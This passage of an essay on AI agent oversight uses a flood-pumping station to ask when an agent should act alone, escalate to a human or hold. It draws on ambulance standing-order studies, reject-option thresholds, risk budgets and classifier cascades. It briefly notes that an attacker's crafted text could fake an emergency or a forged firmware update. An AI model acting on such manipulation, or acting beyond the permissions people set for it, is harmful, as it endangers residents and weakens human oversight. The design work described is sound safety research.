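| Read the sensors | Standing permission | None |
| Slow a pump | Protective action | One pump at a time, with the canal below a marked level |
| Restart a pump controller | Conditional permission | The pump has already stopped and the canal is rising |
| Open the relief gate | Conditional permission | The utility and the farmer have agreed in advance, and the canal is about to overflow |
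| Install a firmware update | Never without an answer | None |

Reading the sensors changes nothing outside the station, so the agent has no reason to ask first.

An overheating motor may burn out before the duty engineer replies, and slowing its pump unnecessarily does little harm, so the agent should slow it even if it's unsure. The conditions are needed because slowing every pump at once would protect the motors but flood the town. When the canal is nearly full, slowing even one pump to save its motor could cause a flood, so the list needs a separate line for that case.

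Restarting a controller is less clear. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed system of rules for companies' AI agents, gives restarting a safety-critical industrial process as an example of an action that needs human approval. If nobody responds in time, the system cancels or holds the action, and the process stays off. This would suit the station on a dry day, when a technician can come in the morning. In heavy rain, if the pump has already stopped, a failed restart loses little and a successful one may keep water out of people's homes. If the pump is still running at half speed, a failed restart would stop it completely, so the agent should hold off.

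In dry weather, the utility and the farmer can agree on compensation and on the water level at which the relief gate may open. The utility can then permit the agent to open the gate at that level without an answer, provided it has tried the control room and seen the rise on more than one gauge. Without such an agreement, opening the gate stays in the class of actions that need an answer, however well the agent predicts floods. The town may then flood because nobody picked up the phone, which is a strong reason to talk to the farmer early.

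The firmware update is the easiest action to sort, because it can wait and because a defective file could disable the software the agent would need to repair the damage. Even an agent that was better at installing updates would still need the engineer to confirm that the file is genuine and that the utility wants it installed.

### When holding is irreversible too

Several recent proposals would treat the relief gate differently. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) requires human confirmation of irreversible actions "regardless of apparent compliance" with an agent's other rules. In its example, an agent that orders stock for supermarkets refers a $45,000 purchase to a manager. Waghmare and Sufi suggest the policy "Never autonomous" for irreversible actions, although a person can explicitly authorise one. Under the rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*,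 an agent also escalates every irreversible action.

This is a good rule when holding keeps the choice open. If an agent waits before deleting a database, the manager can still decide whether to delete it, which is no longer possible once the agent has deleted it.

The rule fails at the relief gate because holding can also be irreversible. If the agent escalates and nobody answers within 25 minutes, it can no longer prevent the overflow, and the damage to the houses is at least as permanent as the damage to the crop. The rule covers only the consequences of acting, so an agent that follows it would let the houses flood without comparing the two losses. Economists have met the same problem in environmental policy. A company can't recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, but if it waits, some of the damage from its pollution is permanent too, so irreversibility alone doesn't show whether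 to act early or late.

Even a purchase order can expire. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study a business that can buy from a cheap supplier before an improved forecast arrives, or from a dearer one before or after it. For the options that will still be open later, they compare two quantities:

- The information gain, δ, is how much better the business does on average by choosing after the new forecast instead of before it, if the order goes out late in both cases.
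- The delay cost, c, is an upper limit on what the business can lose by placing any given order later.

Waiting then improves the expected result of choosing among those options by at least δ − c. If c is no larger than δ, the business can leave them open and decide now only whether to take the options that are about to expire or let them go. But when Liu and colleagues added a surcharge of more than about 0.54 per unit for late orders from the more expensive supplier, the best choice in some situations was to order from that supplier early.

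The firmware update at the pumping station has no deadline, and the engineer's check could reveal a forged file, so the agent should wait. It has only 25 minutes to prevent an overflow, so it has to decide about the overflow first. If the agent waits during an outage, it gets new sensor readings and the link may recover. If the link is very unlikely to recover in time, the agent gains almost nothing by waiting for the engineer. This reasoning holds only if someone has put a value on the crop and the houses, and if the agent is entitled to choose.

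A better rule is to escalate an irreversible action when waiting keeps the choice open, and otherwise to have people decide in advance which loss the agent should risk. A general exception for emergencies would weaken the protection, because the agent may be wrong about the emergency. An exception limited to one gate, one water level and two gauges gives a mistaken agent much less room to act, though a fault that affects both gauges could still defeat the protection.

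Another problem with applying Waghmare and Sufi's scheme to machines is that it requires approval for every physical change. Applied literally, it would make the agent ask before slowing an overheating pump. They designed the scheme for software tools, where waiting for approval usually does less damage than it would to a hot motor.

### What ambulance crews do without asking

Ambulance services have the longest record of dividing decisions this way. Their standing orders are standing permissions, and researchers have compared them with live orders since the 1980s.

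In *On-Line Medical Direction* (Wuerz, Swope and colleagues, 1995), independent observers recorded radio consultations between 50 ambulance staff and ten emergency physicians at a university hospital. The physicians gave orders in 47 of 245 cases (19%), and some of these orders were for treatments that the crews could already give. The radio conversations averaged about four minutes, roughly a third of the time available for treatment before the ambulance reached the hospital.

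*Comparison of Interventions in Prehospital Care by Standing Orders* (Holliman, Wuerz and colleagues, 1994), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern in 1,008 reports from an urban paramedic service over six months. Crews performed 2,453 of 2,624 treatments (93.5%) under standing orders. Physicians gave 171 orders in 143 cases. Of these orders, 59 only repeated what the standing orders already required or allowed, and 21 were for further doses of drugs the crew had already started. In 61 cases, about one in 16, the physician ordered something potentially beneficial that the standing orders didn't include or the paramedic hadn't done.

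Wuerz and colleagues concluded from these figures that live direction plays an important role, while Holliman and colleagues concluded that the service could use it more selectively. Both can be right, because the physician added nothing in most cases and possibly something valuable in a few. A good list would identify those few cases in advance. Holliman and colleagues also found an error rate of 0.6% for paramedics and 1.8% for physicians. Physicians were more likely to give orders in cases that the standing orders hadn't settled, so the difference doesn't show that paramedics have better judgement.

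Standing orders often save time. Pointer, Osur and colleagues reported that standing orders cut about five minutes from the time at the scene. Their follow-up, *The Impact of Standing Orders on Medication and Skill Selection* (1991), compared three six-week periods in Alameda County, California, each with a different level of hospital control. It found no significant difference in hospital outcomes. Crews free to treat without asking also gave fewer drugs and started fewer intravenous lines in non-critical cases. The researchers acknowledged several potential flaws in their method.

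*On-line medical command in theory and practice* (Erder, Davidson and Cheney, 1989) found that, in another system, live contact was associated with eight more minutes at the scene, while physicians departed from the written protocol in only 3.7% of calls. But *Standing Orders for Field Intravenous Lines Do Not Shorten Prehospital Time* reports a trial that assigned 521 trauma patients by odd and even days and found that standing orders saved no time. The benefit of standing orders may depend on whether the crew would otherwise have had to wait.

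The evidence on quality of care is less consistent. Rottman, Schriger and colleagues (1997), in *On-Line Medical Control Versus Protocol-Based Prehospital Care*, studied patients with chest pain, shortness of breath or altered consciousness. Specially certified nurses directed the care of the first 287 by radio, and paramedics treated the next 294 under written protocols. Reviewers who didn't know each patient's group judged 7.4% of treatment decisions inappropriate under radio direction and 5.1% under protocols. Time at the scene fell by one minute. The improvement was barely distinguishable from chance, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Erder and colleagues' figures favour live contact. Health improved in 5.5% of the patients whose crews made contact and in 3.2% of the others, though the two groups may have differed to begin with.

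By 2016, one large system in Massachusetts had moved nearly everything to standing orders. Rai, Tennyson and Marshall (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls*, listened to a year of recorded calls from crews to an on-call physician. They counted 519 calls, which lasted 3.06 minutes on average. The services involved respond to more than 120,000 EMS calls a year, so crews consulted the physician in under 1% of responses. The true rate may be higher, because the study didn't include crews' radio conversations with the hospitals they were driving to.

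The most common reason for calling was that a patient refused care (167 cases, 32.3%). The physician spoke directly with 48 of these patients, and five changed their minds. Other crews asked which level of ambulance care a hospital transfer needed, or requested the order that state rules require before a crew can stop resuscitation. Many of these questions concern a patient's rights or the limits of a crew's authority, so even a more skilled paramedic would have to ask them. The relief gate raises the same kind of question.

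Reducing contact also creates a new kind of mistake. *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies* (Kowark, Felzen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in Aachen, Germany, of 3,531 patients with severe but not immediately life-threatening conditions. Some received an ambulance crew that could reach a physician by video, and the rest received a crew and a physician who travelled to the scene. Crews with the video link decided that 57.8% of their patients needed no physician, compared with 6.4% in the other group.

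An independent committee linked just one harmful event among the 3,220 analysed patients to the type of service. This is reassuring, but the researchers had expected a rate of about 2%, so the trial provides little evidence about rare harms. In the one harmful event, a crew with the video link did not treat a patient's dangerously high blood pressure as guidelines required, and the remote physician could not correct the error because the crew had decided not to involve them. The patient's heart stopped within 24 hours because of bleeding in the brain. A list for an AI agent should therefore also name the situations in which the agent must refer the case even if it sees no need to act.

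### Two county rules for a silent radio

These studies compared ways of working when the crew could normally reach someone, so they are evidence about standing permissions but not about what a crew should do when it needs an order and can't get one. Two Californian counties answer that second question in opposite ways.

San Diego County Emergency Medical Services Office's *Communications Failure* (2025) allows a crew to give treatments from the county's protocols that normally need a hospital's order if it cannot establish or keep voice contact and reasonably judges that delay may endanger the patient. Routine busy radio traffic doesn't count as a failure unless the crew has made reasonable attempts to reach more than one hospital. The crew must keep trying to make contact and must afterwards report what it did. Tuolumne County's *Advanced Life Support without Base Hospital Contact Report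 Form* provides for similar reports of treatment that a crew started without the required order.

Yolo County Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Communication Failure* (2018) lets crews who lose contact continue the care that their protocols allow without a physician's order. Procedures and drugs that require an order "shall not be performed/administered" while contact is down, and the policy makes no exception for a patient in danger.

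The argument for San Diego's rule is strong, because a patient can die while the crew is redialling. The crew is trained, can see the patient and can use only treatments the county has already approved. If the patient would probably die while the crew waited, forbidding the treatment would not protect the patient from error.

Yolo's rule keeps the physician's order as a check on the crew's assessment. Under San Diego's rule, the crew also judges whether delay is dangerous, so if it misreads the patient, the same mistake can lead it to give the wrong drug and to believe that it can't wait. A ban is also easier for a tired crew to follow and easier to audit. It does little harm if the county has already moved the urgent, well-understood treatments to standing orders, because the treatments left on the physician's list are then mainly ones that can wait or that crews often misjudge.

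The better rule therefore depends on what is on the list. Neither policy cites outcome data. Each county applies a single rule to its whole list of order-only treatments, but a designer can choose a rule for each item. At the pumping station, opening the relief gate and installing an update need different rules. Yolo's rule would keep the gate shut while the town flooded, and San Diego's would let the agent install a forged update labeled as a fix for an urgent pump fault.

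### From paramedics to AI agents

The method of writing the list carries over well to AI agents. Like Holliman and colleagues, an agent's designers can record how often the remote check changes a decision, how long it takes, and which requests only repeat existing instructions. They can then replace those requests with standing permissions and keep the check for the decisions it improves.

These error rates do not carry over to AI agents. The paramedics in the studies have training, a licence and experience of patients, which they need to fill the gaps in their standing orders. A crew told to treat chest pain will notice that the patient has also been stabbed. An AI agent may follow the same instruction competently in a thousand tests and still miss something its designers never mentioned.

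Bandara and colleagues base their system on a comparison between agents and employees, and they list three limits to it. A language model can give different answers to the same question. It works out how to apply its rules each time, without the years of practice through which people absorb theirs. It is also easier to manipulate with crafted text than people are, since they generally resist crude attempts to talk them out of their norms. The last two limits matter most for conditional permissions, because an attacker who can convince the agent that there is an emergency can also make it use the permission.

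Copies of an agent also share weaknesses. If one paramedic misreads a protocol, the next crew may read it correctly, but if a utility installs the same model at forty stations, a storm that causes an error at one may cause it at all of them, and forty relief gates could open in the same hour. Holliman and colleagues' 0.6% rate came from many people making separate mistakes. Identical agents with the same average rate could make their mistakes at the same time and cause one large disaster.

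Agents also have some advantages over ambulance recruits. They don't tire, and designers can put an agent through thousands of simulated outages before it handles a real one. These tests should include cases in which the right choice is to do nothing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with tasks that it should decline or question, and scores both, so an agent can't do well by always acting or always refusing. In one task where the agent should have held back, leading models behaved in four different ways, only one of which was correct. So a utility can't assume that a permission it has tested with one model will be safe with another.

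For a new agent, Yolo's rule is the safer starting point. The utility can then convert individual lines to conditional permissions as the agent passes tests on them, beginning with the relief gate, where the ban is most dangerous. German ambulance law requires a physician to attend in person if the treatment needs one and the remote physician can't be reached. Similarly, until the agent passes the gate tests, the utility can station an engineer at the gate when heavy rain is forecast.

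## Setting the threshold between deciding, asking and holding

Even when the station's list allows the agent to take a decision alone, the agent must still judge each case. Before restarting a pump, for example, it must estimate how likely that restart is to do harm. Designers can set thresholds on that likelihood so that the agent acts when the risk is low, holds when it is high and asks in between. The right thresholds depend on the seriousness of each kind of mistake and the burden of asking. They apply only to actions the agent is allowed to decide on, so it may not install a firmware update however low it estimates the risk to be.

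### Chow's rule

The oldest rule of this kind comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best policy for a machine that classifies items and may decline to classify some. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. Let p be the probability that an item belongs to the positive class, and let c be the penalty for declining, on a scale where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The machine labels the item "positive" if p is above 1 − c, labels it "negative" if p is below c, and declines in between.

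Suppose a mail-sorting machine has to tell a handwritten 7 from a 1, and a clerk's time costs a fifth as much as a misdirected letter, so c is 0.2. If the machine assigns a 70% probability to 7, answering would cost 0.3 on average, so it should pass the letter to the clerk. At 90%, answering would cost 0.1 on average, so it should sort the letter itself. If c were above 0.5, the machine would never use the clerk, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

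The machine's action depends only on which side of a threshold p is on, so it does the same thing at 0.88 as at 0.96 if no threshold lies between them. Near a threshold, a small error in p can change the action. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

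The rule also assumes that the item resembles those the machine learned from. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, such as a 7 that looks like a 1, from novel ones, such as a letter in an unfamiliar script. A model can be confidently wrong about a novel case, and no threshold on its confidence will catch that error. The paper describes a separate filter that screens out unfamiliar inputs before they reach the model. At the pumping station, such a filter might stop the agent from relying on a broken gauge that reports an impossible water level.

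### A single threshold for acting or asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply similar reasoning to an agent that can act or ask. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) times the cost of an error, on average. It should therefore ask whenever p is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

The threshold is 75% if an error is four times as bad as a question, and 95% if it is twenty times as bad. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected loss, provided the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent that always overrates its accuracy by ten percentage points and uses a threshold of 75% will act whenever its true accuracy is above 65%.

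Language models don't reliably follow this rule on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models was as likely to act as to ask. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. They also told a small Qwen model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. It made the better choice given that ratio in 64% of cases, compared with 62% without that information and 79% when it had the information and could also reason at length.

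Training the model on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. A few lines of ordinary code can do the arithmetic, so it is better to keep the comparison outside the model and put the effort into estimating p.

A single confidence threshold for every action ignores the stakes. An agent that always asks when its confidence is below 95% would ask too often about trivial actions and too rarely about dangerous ones. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead had agents weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the burden on the user. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping.

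### Two thresholds for unequal mistakes

An agent that can also hold needs two error costs, because wrongly acting and wrongly holding rarely do equal damage. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, derive a rule for this case. They study hierarchical inference, a cascade whose first stage runs on a device and whose stronger stage is remote. Applied to an agent's actions, their symbols have these meanings:

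- f is the probability, as the local model estimates it, that the action would be harmful.
- δ₋₁ is the cost of a miss, which here means carrying out a harmful action.
- δ₁ is the cost of a false alarm, which here means holding back a harmless action.
- β is the cost of asking.

Acting has an expected loss of δ₋₁ × f, because a miss occurs only if the action is harmful. Holding has an expected loss of δ₁ × (1 − f), because a false alarm occurs only if the action is harmless. Asking has a loss of β if the remote check is always right. The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Asking is better than acting when f is above β/δ₋₁, and better than holding when f is below 1 − β/δ₁, so the agent acts below the lower threshold, holds above the upper one and asks between them. When misses and false alarms carry the same loss, this is Chow's rule.

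Suppose a pump at the station has stopped while the canal is rising. If debris has jammed it, a restart could burn out the motor and put the pump out of service for weeks. We assign a loss of 100 to a harmful restart, 5 to wrongly leaving the pump off, and 1 to calling the control room. The station's list requires the agent to try to reach the control room before any restart, and the calculation shows when that call is worth making.

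| Chance that the restart is harmful (f) | Average cost of acting | Average cost of holding | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Act |
| 0.04 | 4 | 4.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.30 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Hold |

The lower threshold is 1/100, or 0.01, and the upper one is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. If the penalty for asking is 3 instead of 1, the agent asks only when f is between 0.03 and 0.40. The two thresholds meet when the penalty is δ₁δ₋₁/(δ₁ + δ₋₁), which is 500/105, or about 4.76. Above that penalty, the agent never asks. It acts if f is below 5/105, or about 0.048, and otherwise holds.

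A worse link therefore makes the optimal agent take greater risks without asking. When the penalty for a call is 1, the agent restarts the pump without asking only if the risk is below 1%. When the penalty is too high for calls to be worthwhile, it accepts risks of up to 4.8%. It also holds in cases it would otherwise have asked about, such as one with a 30% risk.

This follows from the costs, but a designer may reasonably object that an outage is a bad time to relax a safety limit. The storm that weakens the satellite signal may also clog the gauges, which would make f less trustworthy. The designer can instead keep the acting threshold at 0.01 and let the agent hold more often. With these costs, the extra caution adds at most about 4 per decision, even if f is accurate. That seems reasonable if the local model has never been used in a storm.

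### Asking over an unreliable link

The cost of asking also depends on who else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* separates the cost of interrupting a person, the cost of that person's time and the cost of delay. If the person is available in any given period with probability a, an agent waits 1/a periods on average. When two agents are waiting, answering one keeps the other waiting longer. Suppose delay costs one agent 4 per period and the other 1, and the person is available half the time. If the person answers the more urgent agent first, the other waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2. A call from a pumping station might therefore cost 1 in a dry week and 3 in a storm, when the same engineer has thirty-nine other canals to attend to.

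The paper also finds that an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner, because it loses less by waiting for an answer. In one example, the chance that the human had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent had one more unit of such work. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

So far the calculation assumes that an answer always comes. Let q be the chance that none does, and let L be the expected loss if the agent decides alone, which is the cheaper of acting and holding. Assume for now that delay does no harm and that the remote check is always right. An agent that asks pays β whatever happens, and with probability q it must then decide alone anyway. Asking costs β + qL on average, so it is worthwhile when

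β < (1 − q) × L.

If a restart has a 4% chance of harm, deciding alone has an expected loss of 4. A call that adds a loss of 1 is then worth making as long as fewer than 75% of calls fail, so calling can be worthwhile even over a very poor link. A 50% failure rate has the same effect as doubling the loss from each call, and the agent then asks only when the chance of harm is between 2% and 60%. Once about 79% of calls fail, it shouldn't ask about any restart.

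Delay and mistakes by the remote check both reduce the value of asking. Let D be the damage done while the agent waits for an answer that never comes, and let r be the average loss from wrong answers. Asking is then worthwhile when β + qD is less than (1 − q) × (L − r). In this example, r is 0.88 for a check that is wrong one time in ten, with 0.40 from approving harmful restarts and 0.48 from refusing harmless ones.

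| Assumptions, with f = 0.04 and a call costing 1 | Asking pays until this share of calls fails |
|---|---|
| The check is always right and delay is harmless | 75% |
| The check is wrong one time in ten | 68% |
| Each unanswered call costs 2 in delay | 50% |
| Both problems occur | 41% |

*Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (Moothedath, Champati and Gross, 2023) makes a similar correction for an imperfect remote model. It adds the remote model's error rate, multiplied by the cost of each error, to the cost of asking. If the total exceeds the cost of a local mistake, the device should always decide alone.

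If the reviewer is poor, asking may not be worthwhile even over a perfect link. Suppose the duty engineer approved every harmless restart but caught only 14% of the harmful ones, about the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Following the engineer's answers would reduce the expected loss from 4 to about 3.5. That reduction is only half the loss the call itself adds, so the agent would do better to decide alone unless the utility can find a better reviewer.

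Designers should not treat q or the reviewer's error rate as fixed. Dang (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, notes that clinicians may be available only during their shifts. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to refer the next case. In their tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, their method adapted to changes in the expert's reliability better than earlier methods did. The station could likewise estimate q from the last hour's calls instead of the yearly average, which mostly reflects dry days.

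### Guessed costs and rare disasters

The costs of 100, 5 and 1 are guesses, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. Some errors in these guesses hardly matter. If wrongly leaving the pump off costs 10 instead of 5, the upper threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.90, and few cases are likely to fall between the two. But if a harmful restart costs 1,000 instead of 100, the lower threshold drops from 0.01 to 0.001, and the utility would need about 3,000 harmless trials in a row, instead of about 300, to be 95% confident that the true risk is below the threshold.

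The difficulty grows with the size of the possible loss. If a mistake would do a million times as much harm as asking a question, the agent may act alone only when the chance of a mistake is below one in a million. Nobody can estimate a flood model's errors that precisely, so the calculation can't justify letting the agent act alone. The utility then has to keep a person in the decision or limit the damage physically, for example with a gate that opens only partway.

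Average loss can also be a poor guide when one outcome would be disastrous. A 2% chance of losing 100 and a one in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000 have the same average loss, but a small utility could survive only the smaller loss. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating many possible futures and setting two limits, one on the probability of breaking a rule and one on the average loss in the worst cases. Only policies within both limits are then compared on average results. Duffey points out that trading false alarms against catastrophes is a value judgement, so the people who answer for the town should choose the limits, rather than the software's developers.

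### A risk budget for each outage

A threshold applies to each action separately, so small risks can add up. Suppose the agent takes fifty actions during a long outage, each with a 4% chance of harm. Every action passes the threshold of 0.048. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action causes harm is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

The agent was still right to act if we judge by average cost, which was 200 for the fifty actions and would have been 240 for holding every time. But this comparison adds up the harms as if they were separate, and three motors burning out in one night may cause a flood as well as three repair bills. If the local model underestimates the risk in heavy rain, it may also repeat that error in all fifty decisions. If the true risks are 6% instead of 4%, the fifty actions cost 300 on average, which is more than holding.

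A risk budget limits the total risk of the agent's offline actions. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this inequality to divide an allowed risk among several constraints. If the utility accepts a 5% chance of at least one harmful offline action per outage, the agent must keep the sum of f over all its actions at or below 0.05. It could restart one pump at a risk of 4% and make ten adjustments at 0.1% each, and would then have to stop.

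The inequality holds even when the harms have a common cause, so the utility doesn't have to assume independence. It is slightly too strict, but this hardly matters for small budgets. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives an example in which a 1% budget leads to a true risk of about 0.99%.

The budget is only as reliable as the estimates of f. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the allowed risk equally among all steps and subtracts a margin for calibration error from each share. With a budget of 5% and fifty actions, each share is 0.1%. If the local model's estimates can be wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points, the margin uses up the whole share and the agent can't act. It is more practical to divide the budget unequally and keep most of it for the few actions that matter in a storm.

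*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes how an agent might use such a budget. The agent compares the estimated risk of each step with what remains. It takes the step if it fits, and stops afterward if the step uses up the budget exactly. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent rejects it and looks for an alternative. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) similarly describes deducting a cautious charge for each action from a reserve. If the reserve can't cover the charge, the agent must choose something safer or escalate. An offline agent holds instead of escalating.

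Holding can flood the town, so the utility shouldn't let minor actions early in a storm exhaust the budget. It can reserve part of the budget for the relief gate and exempt protective actions such as slowing an overheating pump. It also has to define when an outage ends. A satellite link may come back for ten seconds at a time, and if each return refills the budget, the agent has no effective limit. The budget should refill only after the remote check has reviewed what the agent did.

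Several agents can together exceed a shared limit even when each stays within its own. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000, counting only losses it couldn't recover by cancelling or reselling. When a price alert led many agents to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. With a thousand agents, the total reached 48 times the limit.

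A shared account that reserved part of the limit before each purchase kept every run within it. The account approved all the routine orders before the rush, but only 14% of those during it. It also depended on accurate charges. When the charges were half of what they should have been, the total exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When they were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. Overcharging is the safer mistake for a purchasing department, which will soon notice that orders aren't arriving, but it is less safe for a pumping station, where failing to take permitted actions can flood people's houses.

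The simulation also shows that charges can look correct but fail because of a common cause. In another test, the price alert also made losses harder to recover, so companies got back an average of 25% of an order's value instead of 75%. The account still used the old charges, and the true losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

Mohammadi notes that a budget spread over several computers needs coordination to be enforceable. Forty pumping stations couldn't coordinate during an outage, so the utility would have to divide the risk budget among them beforehand. An equal split of 5% would give each station 0.125%, which is too little for even one restart at a risk of 1%. The utility would have to accept a larger total, give more to the stations that protect the most houses, or send people to some stations.

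### Learning the thresholds from experience

The two-threshold formula requires an f that is calibrated against the remote check's answers. Many models are not calibrated, so Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues also designed H2T2, an algorithm that learns the thresholds while the device works. It doesn't retrain either model. It proceeds as follows:

1. It lists every pair of lower and upper thresholds on a coarse grid, which gives 136 pairs at the resolution in their experiments, and assigns all pairs the same weight.
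2. For each new case, it picks a pair at random, with heavier pairs more likely. If f falls between the two thresholds, it refers the case to the remote model.
3. If f falls outside them, it usually decides locally, but with a small probability ε it refers the case anyway.
4. It estimates what each pair would have cost on this case and reduces the weights of the expensive pairs.

The random referrals are necessary because the device gets the remote model's answer only for cases it refers. Suppose the local model gives an f of 0.005 to restarts that are harmful one time in twenty. An agent that refers only doubtful cases would never refer these, so the remote check could never correct the error. A burnt-out motor might reveal the mistake, but when the agent wrongly holds a restart, there is no evidence that the restart would have worked.

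If ε is 5%, H2T2 refers one confident case in twenty and counts each error it finds there twenty times, so that it also represents the nineteen cases it didn't check. The selection has to be random because if the device chose the confident cases that looked slightly suspicious, it would overestimate its errors and still miss errors in cases that looked normal.

Moothedath and colleagues prove that the total extra loss compared with the best fixed pair of thresholds grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. The upper bound on extra loss per case therefore halves when the number of cases rises eightfold. For 10,000 cases, their formula for ε gives about 6% if asking carries the highest loss they allow.

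Tests of H2T2 used medical images, phishing websites and pictures of cats and dogs, and assigned a loss of 1 to a miss and 0.7 to a false alarm. Its overall loss was up to 55% lower than that of an earlier online method with a single threshold, although the gain on phishing was marginal. The most relevant test for an agent in unfamiliar conditions used a model trained on chest scans to judge breast tissue. On its own, this model was right in only 45% of cases, with misses in 38% and false alarms in 17%. H2T2 cut misses to below 1% but raised false alarms to 28%.

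The method in *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (Chattopadhyay, Sutar and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and refers every case at first. It stops referring cases at a given confidence level only when it has enough evidence that deciding locally leads to a lower loss than asking, and resumes if that becomes uncertain. Its extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, much more slowly than H2T2's. The method assumes that a more confident model is at least as likely to be right, which held in the paper's image tests with rare exceptions. This is the more sensible starting point for a new safety agent, because the agent makes local decisions only after there is enough evidence to support them.

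Both methods treat the remote model's answer as correct, so they tune the local model's thresholds to match that answer, whether or not it is right. Learning is harder when there are several levels, such as a station computer, a larger model and an engineer. *Online Learning for Multi-Layer Hierarchical Inference under Partial and Policy-Dependent Feedback* (2026) studies such chains, where feedback comes only from the last level a case reaches, which depends on the choices made along the way.

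During an outage the agent gets no remote feedback, so it has to use the thresholds it learned while the link was up. It learned them mainly on dry days, when the link works and restarts are rarely urgent. The utility can partly correct for this by having the agent refer a larger share of decisions at random in heavy rain, while the satellite signal lasts, and by sending those referrals to the larger model to save the engineer's time.

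## What classifier cascades show about trusting the local model

The thresholds for acting alone depend on the local model's estimates, such as the chance that a restart will do harm. The remote check can correct some bad estimates while the link is up, but nobody can correct them during an outage. The utility therefore needs to find out beforehand whether the local model is less confident when it is wrong. Research on classifier cascades helps because every cascade lets a simpler model settle some cases alone, and engineers have measured the resulting errors.

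### The face detector of 2001

The best-known early cascade finds faces in photographs. It examines a huge number of small, overlapping squares in each picture, nearly all of which contain wall, sky or clothing. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, saved computing time by discarding most of these squares almost immediately. Their first stage measures two patterns of light and dark, one of which is whether the area around the eyes is darker than the cheeks. In their validation pictures, this stage could keep every face while rejecting 60% of the squares without faces.

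Squares that pass go on to a slightly more thorough stage, and so on through 38 stages. If any stage rejects a square, the software doesn't check that square again. The software reports a face only if the square passes every stage.

In a later journal version, Viola and Jones work through the arithmetic for a cascade of ten stages. If each stage keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade keeps about 90% of all faces (0.99¹⁰). If each stage also lets through 30% of the squares without a face, about six in a million of those squares pass all ten (0.3¹⁰). A stage can therefore let through many squares without a face, provided it almost never rejects a face.

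These rates can be multiplied only because each one is measured on the squares that reach that stage. The easy squares drop out early, so later stages get harder ones and make more false detections at the same detection rate. Similarly, a remote check that is right about 99% of ordinary pump decisions may do much worse on the ones the local model escalates, so the utility should test it on those.

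A cascade mainly saves computation. Viola and Jones compared ten small classifiers in sequence with one large classifier that used as many features as all ten combined. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

### Which verdict the local model may give alone

Later stages of the face detector can reject a patch of wall that an earlier stage wrongly passed, but they can't recover a face that an earlier stage wrongly rejected. A safety cascade has the same asymmetry. When its designers decide which verdict the local model may give without the remote check, they also decide which kind of error becomes permanent.

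| Verdict the local model may give alone | Errors that nobody corrects | What happens when the link drops and undecided actions wait |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" | Misses | Actions that look harmless continue, and flagged ones wait |
| "Harmful" | False alarms | Every action waits or is blocked |
| Either one, when confident | Confident errors of both types | Clear cases continue, and doubtful ones wait |

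A local model that may only block actions is a poor choice for an agent with an unreliable link, because nobody can approve actions during an outage. If the utility let every action the model didn't block go ahead, the harmful ones it missed would go through. Designers normally tune such a filter to avoid false alarms, since no one corrects them, and rely on the remote check to catch the harmful actions it misses.

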